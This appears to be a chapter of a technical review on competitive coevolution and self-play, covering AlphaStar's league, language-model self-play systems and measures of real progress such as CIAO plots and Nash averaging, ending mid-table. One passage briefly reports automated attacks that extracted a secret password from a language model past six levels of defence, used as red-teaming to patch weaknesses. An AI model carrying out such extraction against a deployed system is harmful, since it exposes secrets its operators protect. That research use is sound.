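With the squared weighting, the agent wins only about a fifth of its training games. An agent that almost never wins has hardly any successes to learn from, so for main exploiters and struggling main agents AlphaStar used the last function in the table, which favours opponents of about the agent's own strength.

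An opponent's weight rises if the agent forgets how to beat it. If the agent's win rate against the first opponent drops from 90% to 30%, that opponent's share of the games goes from 0.9% to 31.6%, and stays high until the agent relearns how to beat it. But an opponent that the agent beats every time has a weight of zero and never appears in training, so training games can't show a later drop in the win rate against it. AlphaStar therefore ran separate evaluation games to keep its win-rate estimates current.

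Prioritising also changes the agent's objective. Suppose an agent beats 99 frozen players 95% of the time and one exploiter only 5% of the time. Its average win rate is 94.1%, so if it trains against all of them equally often, it has little to gain from learning to beat the exploiter, which it meets in one game in 100. With the squared weighting, it meets the exploiter in 78% of its games. Vinyals and colleagues describe this weighting as an approximation to maximising the worst result instead of the average one.

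### What the parts of the league contributed

Vinyals and colleagues ran shorter experiments, on one map with Protoss against Protoss, to measure the effect of each part of the training. In one comparison, they varied how main agents chose opponents, without any exploiters. They rated the agents with Elo, which is based on game results, and measured forgetting by each agent's win rate against the past version of itself it did worst against, averaged over training.

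| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current agents only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current agents, half prioritised past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents that trained only against current agents became almost as strong as those that trained against both current and past agents, but they forgot much more. The mixed group's 21-point lead in rating means winning about 51% of games on this scale. Agents that trained only against past agents forgot little but learned slowly.

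Another comparison added the exploiters.

| League | Elo of main agents | Performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

The last column measures how well a league does when it and its rivals each choose the mixture of players that is hardest to exploit. The 284 points between the first and last rows mean that the main agent from the full league would win about 67% of games against the one trained without exploiters. This comparison somewhat favours the full league, because the test opponents included 40 exploiters from a full league, a kind of opponent that agents trained without exploiters had never met. Each rating is precise because it rests on 11,000 games, but those games do not show how much repeating the training would change the result.

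The league also depended heavily on human games. An agent trained without them reached a rating of 149, while the standard setup reached 1,540. Plain imitation without league training reached 936. The system penalised agents for diverging from the imitation network and rewarded the main agents for following build orders from human games. The designers thus controlled the starting strategies and the direction of exploration as well as the opponents.

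The final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the public StarCraft II server. Vinyals and colleagues also calculated the equilibrium among all players in the league at each point in training. It put most of its weight on recent players, which they took as evidence that the league was not cycling through the same strategies.

### Learning instead of reproduction

AlphaStar's agents do not improve by leaving more offspring. After its games, each agent adjusts the weights of its own network in the direction that makes winning more likely. Write θ for the weights, p for the opponent mix and α for the size of the step. Leaving out the penalties and extra rewards, the update is

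θ ← θ + α · (the gradient of f(θ, p) with respect to θ)

The objective f(θ, p) depends on the population, as fitness does in competitive coevolution. But the league has no selection rule S to turn fitness into the next generation. A main agent that wins 60% of its games and one that wins 40% both continue training, and both add a frozen copy to the league every 2 billion steps. The league's closest equivalent to reproduction is that an exploiter adds its copy early if it wins more than 70% of its games, but that copy never learns again.

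Frequency dependence can therefore shape agents without differential reproduction. Gradient training can also change a network's strategy to one that nobody in the population had played, whereas selection rules that adjust the shares of existing types can lose a type but cannot create one.

An earlier DeepMind system did both. Its agents played Capture the Flag, a team mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena. The only result that counted was which team won after several minutes of play, which gave the agents very little information about which of their thousands of actions had been useful. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the designers handled this by training a population of competing agents and letting the rewards evolve. Each agent learned by gradient steps from its own internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag. Meanwhile, population-based training replaced weaker agents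 with altered copies of stronger ones, including their reward weights.

Suppose one agent gets 1 point for picking up a flag and 0.1 for tagging an opponent, while another gets 0.2 and 0.8 for the same events. Each learns to pursue its own points. If the first wins more matches, slightly changed copies of its network and reward weights replace the second agent's. The designers chose which events earned points and made match results the criterion for copying, but the competition determined how much each event was worth. AlphaStar's designers set the extra rewards by hand.

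*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) applied the same combination to language models. It evolved four teachers, which write programming problems, and four students, which solve them. All eight share one frozen model with 7 billion weights, and each has its own small adapter of additional weights. Prioritised fictitious self-play pairs each teacher with a student, and every agent learns by gradient steps. Every ten steps, the algorithm replaces the lowest-rated teacher and the lowest-rated student with altered or merged copies of the best.

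A program checks the answers. If the student solves a problem in a fraction ρ of its attempts, the teacher earns 1 − ρ. The teacher earns nothing if every attempt fails, and loses a point if the problem is invalid. With eight attempts per problem, the teacher earns the most, 0.875, when the student solves the problem exactly once. The rule removes the reward for tests that every solver fails, which is also the purpose of Pagie and Mitchell's scoring of rings and Cartlidge and Bullock's moderate parasites.

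Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared the population with a single model that wrote problems for itself. The single model soon settled on problems it could almost always solve, and stopped improving. In the population, the students' success rate kept rising and falling as the teachers found harder problems. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, the population's members averaged 27.0% and the single model 17.3%. The gap was under two points on two easier programming tests, and on mathematics tests the population averaged 38.2% and the single model 34.1%. Each adapter received the same computation as the single model, so the whole population used several times more. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the replacements from the effect of having distinct teachers and students, which the population would have had with gradient learning alone.

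### Digital Red Queen

A simpler scheme stores every past champion and trains one newcomer at a time. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used it in *Digital Red Queen* (2026) to evolve programs, called warriors, for the 1984 game Core War. Warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 cells, and the simulator executes one instruction from each in turn. They can overwrite one another's code. A warrior dies when an instruction ends its last remaining process, and the last warrior running wins.

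The algorithm begins with a single warrior, w0. In round 1 it evolves a warrior w1 that beats w0, in round 2 a warrior w2 that does well in a battle with both w0 and w1, and so on, without changing the earlier champions. In a battle with N warriors that lasts T steps, the simulator awards N/T points at each step and divides them equally among the warriors still alive. If four warriors all survive the first half of a battle and only one is alive during the second, that one scores 0.5 for the first half and 2 for the second, while the others score 0.5 each. A warrior therefore scores more by surviving and by killing the others early.

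GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model from OpenAI, writes new warriors and rewrites existing ones. Random changes would work poorly because most of them produce broken programs. Within each round, the MAP-Elites algorithm sorts candidates into a grid by how many threads they start and how much memory they use, and each new candidate competes only with the best earlier one in its cell. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, results within rounds became clearly worse, especially in later rounds.

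Opponents stay frozen for the whole round and candidates never fight each other, so the true ranking of any two candidates doesn't change within a round. By the order test, fitness is fixed during the round. Frequency dependence appears only between rounds, when the latest champion joins the opponents.

The objective also changes less in each round. Round t has t stored opponents, of which one is new, so the newcomer makes up half of them in round 2 and a tenth in round 10. If a warrior's score were its average payoff against each opponent separately, adding a champion in round t would change the score by

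(payoff against the new champion − previous average) / t

This difference shrinks towards zero as t grows, no matter what the new champion is like. The formula is only approximate because the real battles put all the warriors in memory together, but the influence of each new champion still shrinks in the same way. If warriors face only the most recent champion, the whole objective changes every round, no matter how long the run lasts.

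Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round, evolving warriors against each of 294 warriors written by people. The evolved programs together beat 89.1% of the human warriors, but because each had evolved to beat its own opponent, a single program beat or tied with only 27.9% on average.

They then ran the full algorithm from 96 human-written warriors and tested each champion against 317 human-written programs that it had not trained against. A champion's generality is the share of these programs that it beats or ties. Average generality rose steadily over the rounds, whether the warriors faced only the latest champion or up to ten past ones. One evolved warrior, picked out as an example, beat 80.1% of the human-written programs and beat or tied 84.5%. Storing ten opponents instead of one cut the total number of rock-paper-scissors loops among the champions by 77%.

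The champions' behaviour also converged, although their code did not. Kumar and colleagues described each champion by its scores against all 317 human programs and found that these scores became more alike across the 96 runs, even though the runs began with different warriors. They compare this with convergent evolution, in which unrelated animals evolve similar traits such as eyes. The effect was weak and visible only across many runs, and their fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an impractical number of rounds.

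Some convergence would have happened anyway. Kumar and colleagues point out that behaviour within one run should settle as the objective changes less and less. Across runs, any two warriors that beat nearly all the human programs must have similar lists of scores, however differently they win, so part of the convergence may reflect rising generality. The runs also shared the same language model, grid and scoring rule. Runs with a different model would show whether the common behaviour comes from the game or from the kinds of programs GPT-4.1 mini tends to write.

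Kumar and colleagues relate their method to fictitious self-play and policy-space response oracles. Unlike both, it puts all past champions into one battle instead of training against a mixture, so it never calculates how much weight to give each champion.

### Self-play with language models

The archive in Digital Red Queen keeps one champion per round. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) compared ways to fill an archive when a language model writes the agents. One of its tasks, Car Tag, resembles Reynolds's game in that a pursuer tries to catch an evader. The model writes a program for each side, receives the results of running the two against each other, and writes a new one. It can therefore jump from one kind of strategy to another, such as from driving in circles to following a wave, where a small mutation would usually break the program.

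They tested three algorithms:

- The vanilla version keeps one program for each side and tries to improve it against the current opponent. It has no archive.
- Novelty-Search Self-Play keeps every program that the model judges to be new, and ignores how well it plays. It never removes one.
- Quality-Diversity Self-Play also keeps every new kind of program. If a program is too similar to one in the archive, the two compete and the archive keeps the better one.

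This method chooses what to store much as MAP-Elites does, but without a grid defined in advance. In Digital Red Queen, the designers decided that threads and memory use were the differences that mattered. Here, a separate model turns each program into a list of 64 numbers, the algorithm finds the stored programs with the closest numbers, and the language model decides whether the new program is really different from them. What counts as diverse therefore depends partly on the models' training as well as on the designers' choices.

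The vanilla and quality-diversity versions both beat strong human-designed strategies for Car Tag, and Dharna and colleagues judge quality-diversity the best overall. In their other task, one side writes attacks to extract a secret password from a language model and the other side writes defences. The attackers got past six increasingly strong levels of defence, and the algorithm could then patch the weaknesses they had found.

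*Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) also applies fictitious play to written text. In its method, Multi-Agent Fictitious Play, a language model writes a policy, a set of instructions for playing one side of a game. Its prompt contains the rules, the current round number and the opponent's "average policy", a single text that combines the opponent's policies from earlier rounds. The model has to write a policy that wins as often as possible against this average policy. A model then receives the finished policy in a separate prompt and plays the game.

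Combining the policies keeps the archive the same length over any number of rounds, but it changes what the newcomer trains against. If an opponent bluffed in every game of one round and never in the next, fictitious play would average the two into an opponent that bluffs in half its games. A written summary might record that average or only the more recent habit. The proof that fictitious play converges in two-player zero-sum games assumes the exact average and the best possible reply to it, and a model that summarises and replies in words guarantees neither.

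*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses no stored opponents. Both players are the same model with different role prompts, and the model trains on recorded matches between them. This takes the least compute, since there is only one set of weights to train, but any change to the model changes both players. AlphaStar's agents forgot most when they trained only against current agents, and a single model that plays both roles has even less exposure to strategies it has stopped using.

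## Telling relative success from real improvement

Digital Red Queen tested its champions against human-written programs that had played no part in their training. Coevolution needs an external measure like this because a score earned inside the population depends on the opponents as much as on the agent. For example, if a host of strength h beats a parasite of strength p with probability h/(h + p), doubling both strengths leaves the host's win rate unchanged.

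| What happened | Host strength | Parasite strength | Hosts' win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Both sides improved | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Only the parasites got worse | 50 | 25 | 67% |
| Both got worse, the parasites faster | 40 | 20 | 67% |

The hosts in the second row are twice as strong as at the start, but their win rate has not changed. In the last row they are weaker than at the start but win more often. In the partition of mean fitness, the environment part has cancelled or outweighed the rest of the change. The average win rate within a single population is even less informative, because it is 50% in every generation.

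Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call plots of relative fitness over time "effectively meaningless", since each generation faced different opponents. Nobody can tell from such a plot whether a run is progressing, cycling or drifting at random. *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* uses the term subjective fitness for the score that drives selection and objective fitness for the quality the designer wants. It attributes coevolution's failures to not knowing whether a rise in subjective fitness means a rise in objective fitness.

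### Local, historical and global progress

In 2009 Miconi distinguished three kinds of progress. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is improvement against the opponents of earlier generations, and global progress is improvement against all possible opponents.

A population that cycles through rock, paper and scissors makes local progress at every step but no historical or global progress.

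Agents can get better at beating opponents from their own run's history (historical progress) without getting better against opponents in general (global progress), and this is harder to spot. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon describe a predator-prey experiment by Nolfi and Floreano. One run scored agents only against the previous generation's champion, and the other also used a hall of fame. The hall of fame made new agents much more reliable against their ancestors' opponents, but in some circumstances those agents lost to agents that had evolved without it.

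Nobody can play all possible opponents in an interesting game, so any estimate of global progress relies on a sample.

### Contests with ancestors

Cliff and Miller introduced the best-known check in 1995, a plot of "Current Individual against Ancestral Opponents", or CIAO. After a run, the best agent of each generation in one population plays the best opponent from its own generation and from every earlier one. The results are plotted on a grid, with darker cells for bigger victories. Steady progress produces smooth changes in shading, because the oldest opponents lose most heavily. Regular cycling produces diagonal bands.

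Suppose the opponents' champions in generations 1 to 6 played rock, paper, scissors, rock, paper, scissors, and the current champion plays rock. It beats the opponent from generation 6, loses to the one from generation 5, draws with the one from generation 4, and repeats that pattern against generations 3, 2 and 1. If the agents were instead numbers that rose by one each generation, with the higher number winning, the current champion would beat all six.

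Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 plots in the literature. Eight showed smooth progress, four were almost uniform and ten looked like tartan, a patchwork of lines and rectangles. None had regular bands. A rectangle appears when both champions keep the same strategy for a while and then one of them switches. Some researchers had taken tartan as a sign of cycling.

To see what real cycling looks like, Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players whose genes were the probabilities of the three moves. The players cycled regularly, about once every 40 generations, and the bands stood out once the image was blurred. But irregular cycling produces a tartan pattern, and so does random drift. Because they expect irregular cycles to be more common, they advise researchers to back up the plot with evidence specific to the problem, such as a record of when each champion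 mostly played paper.

Nolfi and Floreano's master tournament extends the grid to future generations. An agent has never met opponents that evolved after it, so its results against them give some indication of global progress. A run of 500 generations needs 250,000 pairings, more than Miconi and Channon could compute for their simulated creatures. They sampled every tenth champion instead, which takes 2,500 pairings and misses only short-lived changes.

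The smaller grid was also easier to read. Champions with nearly the same list of wins and losses are probably the same kind of creature, and in one run a population seemed to settle on a single type after about generation 120 and then only fine-tune it. The grid also shows forgetting, where a descendant lost to an opponent that its ancestor beat.

Stanley and Miikkulainen's dominance tournament takes even less computation. The first generation's champion is dominant by definition, and a later champion joins the list of dominant agents only if it beats every agent already on it. In rock-paper-scissors, a list that starts with rock adds paper and then stops growing, because scissors loses to rock. In the game of numbers, the list keeps growing. However, the method discards most of the information, and an old champion that never made the list may beat the newest dominant agent.

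All of these tests take their opponents from a single run, so a good result may reflect that run's particular history. Miconi and Channon argue that claims about general strength should be tested against opponents from other runs.

### Opponents from independent runs

Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, put this into practice with simulated robots in a square arena three metres wide. Predators try to touch the prey as soon as possible, and the prey, which are slightly faster, try to avoid it. They compared four algorithms, with ten runs each and 75 billion simulation steps per run:

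- Archive is Rosin and Belew's hall of fame, with ten opponents drawn at random from all past champions.
- MaxSolve* caps the archive at 25,000 opponents and removes those that another stored agent matches or outdoes against opponents from every phase of the run.
- Archive* evolves ten populations that fill one shared archive, which makes the stored opponents more varied.
- Generalist keeps no archive and instead looks for changes that help against some opponents and hurt against others.

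The Generalist algorithm maintains 80 predators and 80 prey. Every 20 generations, it copies ten random agents from one side and picks the ten opponents that do best against them. The copies evolve against those ten opponents. The evolved copies then face all 80 opponents and replace the worst agents on their own side only if they outperform those agents.

Suppose an agent won half its contests against every opponent, and its evolved copy wins 70% against the ten opponents it trained on and 40% against the other 70. The copy's average over all 80 is 43.75%, down from 50%, but its results against the training opponents alone would show a large gain. Generalist discards the copy unless it still outscores one of the weakest agents on its side.

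Nolfi and Pagliuca then took the best predator and the best prey from each of the 40 runs and played every predator against every prey. A predator scores more the sooner it catches the prey, and the prey gets one minus that score.

| Algorithm | Average score of predators | Average score of prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| MaxSolve* | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Archive* | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | 0.57 | 0.72 |

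Generalist's lead over the other three algorithms was statistically significant on both sides, while Archive and MaxSolve* did not differ significantly. Master tournaments indicated that all four made global progress in the long run, but the other three had periods of decline while Generalist improved steadily. When the final robots played opponents from ten earlier phases of their runs, Generalist's did better the older the opponent was, across all ten phases. With Archive and MaxSolve*, this held for only the last four phases.

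The 70 opponents that Generalist holds back help decide which agents survive, so they are not an external measure. The champions of other runs are closer to one, but they come from the same four algorithms, and adding a fifth could change every average in the table. An agent with a high average can also have weaknesses. One Generalist predator caught most prey but spun on the spot without catching a particular prey that moved back and forth in front of it. These results all come from one task, whose two sides Nolfi and Pagliuca had balanced by hand.

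### Random opponents and strong opponents

Random opponents might seem a fairer sample, since no algorithm in the comparison produced them. In Othello, Chong and colleagues found that players evaluated only against random opponents generalised better than players that coevolved. Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues investigated why in *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling* (2013).

Each player was a list of 64 weights, one for each square of the board. It looked one move ahead, added up the weights of the squares each side would hold, and chose the move with the best total. All methods used the same mutation and selection rules and a million games per run, so they differed only in how they assigned fitness. In the two-population versions, the second population was a set of tests that earned fitness for how well they distinguished between candidates. Each method ran 120 times.

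The first measure was the average result over 50,000 games against random players. The second was a tournament in which the final players from each method played against those from every other method.

| Opponents that determined fitness | Points against random players | Points in the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Random players only | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Second population and random players | 86.4% | 51.3% |
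| Own population and random players | 83.6% | 54.9% |
| Own population only | 80.3% | 50.0% |
| Second population only | 80.0% | 46.2% |

Training against random players alone ranks first on one measure, which favours it by using the same kind of opponent, and fourth on the other. To examine the difference, Jaśkowski and colleagues sorted 500,000 random players by strength and tested each method at each level. Players trained only on random opponents did well against weak ones but lost ground as the opponents got stronger. Players that had also faced their own population caught up with them at opponents that score about 68% against random players.

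None of the 500,000 random players scored as much as 80%, whereas the evolved players averaged 80% or more. A random sample therefore contains almost no opponents strong enough to matter in the tournament. Nolfi and Pagliuca similarly object to training on random opponents because such opponents never improve.

Adding random players to coevolution still helped on both measures. This is puzzling if random players are so weak, and Jaśkowski and colleagues can only suggest that they prevent forgetting. The researchers say that which measure identifies the better player depends on the opponents that player will meet, and these are generally unknown. Performance against "all possible opponents" is undefined until the opponents are weighted, and weighting every strategy equally gives a measure dominated by poor players.

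### Correlation with the full set of tests

If a problem has few enough tests, a researcher can score every agent on all of them and check how well the scores used for selection match the results. de Jong (2007) introduced the objective fitness correlation for this purpose. It is the correlation, across the agents in one generation, between the score used for selection and the score on all tests. It equals 1 when the two scores agree perfectly and is negative when selection tends to favour worse agents.

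Here are three hosts on a problem with ten tests, where the current parasites supply only four at a time.

| Host | All ten tests | Four tests, generation 10 | Four tests, generation 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| Y | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Z | 40% | 25% | 50% |
| Correlation with all ten | | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In generation 10 the scores are a rough guide, since they put Z last. By generation 50 the parasites have concentrated on the two tests that X fails, so selection would delete the best host first. De Jong found that the correlation varies a lot during a run and is high when the algorithm improves objective quality.

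*A comparison of evaluation methods in coevolution* (2019) applies the measure to the majority task on rings of nine cells, which have only 512 starting states. A population of 100 rules evolved against 64 starting states under four scoring methods: average score, weighted score, average informativeness and weighted informativeness. The last two also reward an agent for distinguishing between opponents, so a starting state earns credit when one rule solves it and another does not. Weighted informativeness gives less credit for a distinction that many others also make, and combines 30% of that credit with 70% of the average score.

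The correlation started high under all four methods, because a random first population resembles a sample of all cases, and then fell as the populations specialised. In single runs, it was negative in some generations. Weighted informativeness kept it highest, followed by average informativeness, the weighted score and the plain average. Weighted informativeness also produced the best rules, and it improved as fast per generation as an ordinary algorithm that tested every rule on all 512 states, with an eighth of the computation.

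The correlation can show differences between methods that final quality does not show. On rings of 11 cells, it separated the two informativeness methods from the other two, while the quality of the best rules did not separate the plain average, the weighted score and average informativeness. On a second problem, computing the parity of six bits, the correlation showed no clear pattern and the ordinary algorithm beat every form of coevolution. The reported p-values, some below 10⁻⁶⁰, exaggerate the certainty because the tests treat successive generations of the same ten runs as independent observations.

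Computing the correlation requires the full set of tests, so a designer can do it only on problems where exhaustive checking would also work as the fitness function, as it would have in principle for Hillis's sorting networks. In practice, a designer can use the correlation to choose a scoring method on small problems and hope that the choice carries over to large ones.

### Progress while the opponents drift

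A designer without a full set of tests can still keep one opponent constant for a while. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) gives each population a marker, a stored individual that every agent meets in every generation. An agent's fitness combines its result against the marker with its average result against a sample of current opponents. The algorithm adjusts the weights of the two results and replaces the marker when agents do well enough on both. Results against the marker are comparable across generations until it is replaced, which changes the scale.

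In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the method ended very close to the equilibrium of playing each move a third of the time. Its distance from equilibrium, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions, was 0.0005, compared with 0.088 for the same kind of evolution strategy without a marker. With 1,000 moves the gain almost vanished (0.0108 against 0.0114), and policy-space response oracles came about ten times closer to equilibrium. On two coordination games, the strategy without a marker did as well as the one with it. The marker therefore helped against cycling in a small game, but there is little evidence of a broader benefit. Because the marker is also used in training, progress against it would still need to be confirmed on opponents that the run never used.

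### Stable mediocrity and collusion

Contests with ancestors can reveal cycling and forgetting. But a population can stop improving without any visible disturbance, when its agents settle into weak play that suits all of them. Ficici and Pollack called such outcomes mediocre stable states in 1998. Cartlidge and Bullock's two groups of specialists were an example.

The Stag Hunt, one of Shi and colleagues' test games, shows how selection can keep a population at a poor outcome. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag, a hunter who goes for hare always gets 3, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. If a share s of the population hunts stag, a stag hunter averages 4s, which exceeds 3 only when s is above 75%. In a population of hare hunters, a mutant that hunts stag scores close to 0 and leaves no offspring. Every hare hunter keeps scoring 3, and an observer could not tell from the scores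 that 4 was available.

Several established methods got stuck this way. Across 30 runs in Shi and colleagues' comparison, players trained by fictitious play ended with an average probability of cooperating of 0.47, and those trained by policy-space response oracles with 0.23. The spread between runs is consistent with some runs reaching full cooperation and the rest none.

A population can also stop improving in games of pure competition. Suppose all players know a safe line of play that leads to a draw, worth half a point. A player with a half-learned attack averages 0.4 against them, and one that has perfected the attack would average 0.9. Selection removes the half-learned attack every time it appears, so no lineage gets to perfect it. Everyone keeps drawing, so the average score is 0.5, as it would be in a population that was improving quickly.

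In collusion, both sides benefit from weak play. This is a particular risk when one learner both sets the problems and solves them, as in Creus Castanyer and colleagues' experiment, where a single model had a high success rate because its problems had become easy.

Ficici and Pollack built a game in which they could measure such effects. One population generated bit strings, and two others, one friendly and one hostile, tried to predict them. The generators earned points when the friendly predictors guessed right and when the hostile ones guessed wrong. Information theory gives a measure of a string's complexity, so Ficici and Pollack could judge whether the agents were getting more sophisticated without relying on their scores. They could also set the game anywhere between pure cooperation and pure competition.

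In their 1998 work on backgammon, Pollack and Blair used a very crude form of self-play that did not get stuck. A neural network whose weights all started at zero played a slightly mutated copy of itself, and its weights changed when the copy won. The network eventually won about 40% of its games against Pubeval, a standard benchmark program, although such a simple contest could easily have settled into play that suited both sides. Without Pubeval, the run would have shown only that new networks sometimes beat old ones. Pollack and Blair credited the game itself for the progress. The dice keep forcing players into unfamiliar positions, and a player who is behind can often still win, so two players cannot easily settle into a routine. If this explanation is right, self-play that works in backgammon may stall in a game without dice.

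### Ratings and copies

Many researchers summarise contests with Elo ratings, which look more absolute than a win rate. The system gives each player a number R and predicts that player A's average result against B will be

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A rating method sets the players' ratings so that its predictions fit the results as well as possible. A player's rating therefore depends on who else is in the pool, and adding copies of one player is enough to change it.

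Suppose A beats B in 75% of their games, B beats C in 75%, and C beats A in 75%. Each player wins half its games overall, so all three get the same rating. Now suppose copies of C join the pool, every player meets every other equally often, and C's rating is set at zero.

| | One C | Two Cs | Ten Cs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's rating | 0 | −44 | −140 |
| B's rating | 0 | +44 | +140 |
| Elo's prediction for A against B | 50% | 38% | 17% |
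| A's real result against B | 75% | 75% | 75% |

B rises because it has more Cs to beat, and A falls because more Cs beat it, though nobody's play has changed. With extra copies of A instead, C would gain and B would drop to the bottom. A would then rank above B instead of below it, so Elo ratings pass the order test for frequency dependence. This matters for coevolution because selection constantly produces copies, and leagues such as AlphaStar's store many versions of the same agents.

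Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging as a remedy in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). They treat the table of results as a game in which two players each pick an agent from the pool, and compute the equilibrium mixture of agents. If several equilibria exist, they take the one that spreads its weight most evenly. An agent's rating is its log-odds of winning, averaged over that mixture of opponents.

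When A, B and C beat each other in a loop, the equilibrium puts a third on each player. With two copies of C, A and B keep a third each and the copies get a sixth each. Every player's average against the mixture, and so its rating, is zero however many copies of C there are. Equal ratings are a fair description of this loop, but the method gives every agent in any equilibrium mixture a rating of zero, so it cannot separate the players that a designer would most like to compare.

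Work from 2025 extends the idea. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu and colleagues argue that Elo leaderboards built from users' prompts have the same flaw, since similar prompts are each counted separately. They model evaluation as a three-player game and look for equilibria that redundant entries do not affect. Nash averaging handles only two-player zero-sum games, but Marris and colleagues' *Deviation Ratings* gives a rating that copies cannot change in games with any number of players and any payoffs.

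A rating that is protected against copies still doesn't measure progress. If A, B and C all became much stronger and still beat each other in a cycle 75% of the time, Nash averaging would again give each of them zero, and Elo would still rate them equal. But their results against a fixed opponent like Pubeval would improve.

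## Whether relative scoring amounts to natural selection

Designers check a run against an external measure because the run's own scores may no longer reflect what they wanted. By then, opponents that nobody designed have determined for many generations which agents reproduce, much as in natural selection. But the designers wrote the game, the scoring and the rule that copies the winners, which makes the process look more like breeding.

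### Extrinsic and intrinsic adaptation

In 1989, the physicist Norman Packard called adaptation extrinsic if evolution follows a fitness function that somebody specified, and intrinsic if it results from the interactions of the evolving agents without such a function. *Adaptation of Mutation Rates in a Simple Model of Evolution* (Bedau and Seymour, 1995) studies an intrinsic case, a two-dimensional world in which a resource grows back periodically. Whether agents survive and reproduce depends on how well they find the resource and on their internal metabolism. Better foragers leave more offspring, although the program never scores foraging.

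Competitive coevolution falls between the two. The designer wrote the fitness function f(x, p), so adaptation looks extrinsic. But f cannot be computed without the population p, and after the first generation the run produces p.

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, put more weight on what the population supplies. They describe a solitary player who places black stones on a Go board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is a line of stones along the edge, and once the player finds it, there is nothing left to learn. With an opponent playing white stones, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia, because each player's adaptation changes the problem the other has to solve. Leibo and colleagues call such a sequence of challenges an autocurriculum, and they suggest that these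 sequences keep giving evolution new problems without anyone setting them.

They use "endogenous" in a narrower sense than it has in "endogenous selection". They call a challenge exogenous to an agent if it comes from competitors at the same level, and endogenous if it comes from conflict among the agent's own parts. Faster predators are an exogenous challenge to their prey, while worker bees that lay their own eggs are an endogenous challenge to the colony. If one algorithm evolves both predators and prey, the predators are still an exogenous challenge to the prey, but the pressure they put on the prey counts as endogenous selection.

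An autocurriculum need not produce progress. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, Leibo and colleagues write, it "endlessly chases its own tail". They also describe Malthusian reinforcement learning, an algorithm in which each subpopulation grows in proportion to its success. Where resources are limited, agents using a successful strategy multiply and crowd the world until that strategy is no longer good enough.

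### The designer wrote the game

The objection is that the designer wrote both the scoring step F and the selection rule S before the run began. Nobody chose the population at generation 500, but it follows from F, S, the starting population and the random numbers. On this view, the designer specified a game and a procedure, and the agents merely carry out the consequences.

Ficici gave the objection a more precise form in his 2004 dissertation, *Solution Concepts in Coevolutionary Algorithms*. He argued that cycling, forgetting and loss of differences in score all result from a lack of rigour about the solution concept. Every coevolutionary algorithm implements some solution concept, whether or not its designer chose one. For example, a designer who replaces the worse half of a Hawk-Dove population may expect the stable mixture and get only hawks. The rule works as written, and the mistake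 is leaving the intended solution unstated. The remedy is to state that solution and then build an algorithm that implements it, as was done with Nash Memory.

Jaśkowski and Krawiec note in *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution* that cycling, over-specialisation and disengagement are not problems for natural evolution, because it has no externally imposed goals. These outcomes only make it hard to force an algorithm towards the researcher's chosen solution concept. For example, a population of hare hunters that never discovers stag hunting has failed only if someone wanted it to hunt stags. Calling these outcomes failures therefore presupposes a designer with a goal, which fits Ficici's account. But designers would not need to force the algorithm if they already controlled the selection pressure.

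The fact that a designer wrote the rules does not settle whether the selection is natural either, because wild animals also live under rules that do not evolve. The laws of motion determine how fast a gazelle with given legs can run, yet biologists call the selection on its legs natural. How much extra speed helps the gazelle depends on the cheetahs.

### The value of a trait and the criterion for success

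The gazelle's case suggests separating the value of a trait from the criterion for success. A trait's value is how much it adds to its carrier's fitness at a given time. The criterion is the standard that determines how many offspring an agent gets, given what happens to it.

In rock-paper-scissors, the value of playing paper went from +0.25 to −0.25 when scissors became common, so that value depends on the population. The selection criterion was average payoff throughout. If the designer had used each agent's worst result instead, every score would have been −1 and selection would have stopped. The population cannot make or undo that change.

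The order test therefore detects only whether fitness values are endogenous, because two agents can swap ranks even under a formula written entirely by the designer. Ficici's account of the formula and Leibo and colleagues' account of the values are both correct.

In some systems, part of the criterion evolves too. In DeepMind's Capture the Flag population, the agents' internal rewards evolved, although match results still decided which agents the algorithm copied. In nature, no separate step compares results and makes copies. Organisms produce their own offspring, and those that die too early have none.

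### Who controls each channel

A designer can influence selection through the payoff rule, the opponent mix, the credit for each result (how results add up), reproduction (the selection rule) and variation (the mutation settings). Comparing algorithms on each of these shows where the population also influences selection.

The comparison is more useful if it includes a system whose agents copy themselves, such as Avida, a research platform in which the organisms are computer programs. *Host-Symbiont Coevolution in Digital and Microbial Systems* (Zaman, 2014) describes how a program copies its own instructions one at a time, with occasional errors, and then executes an instruction that splits off the copy. Avida places the copy in a random cell, where it replaces any program already there. Programs that copy themselves sooner therefore leave more descendants.

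Avida and Digital Red Queen both descend from the game Core War. Steen Rasmussen added mutations to a system based on Core War, and Tom Ray then built Tierra, in which some self-copying programs evolved to cheat and others later evolved to resist the cheaters. Avida added configurable environments and better data recording.

| System | Payoff rule | Opponent mix | Credit | Reproduction | Variation |
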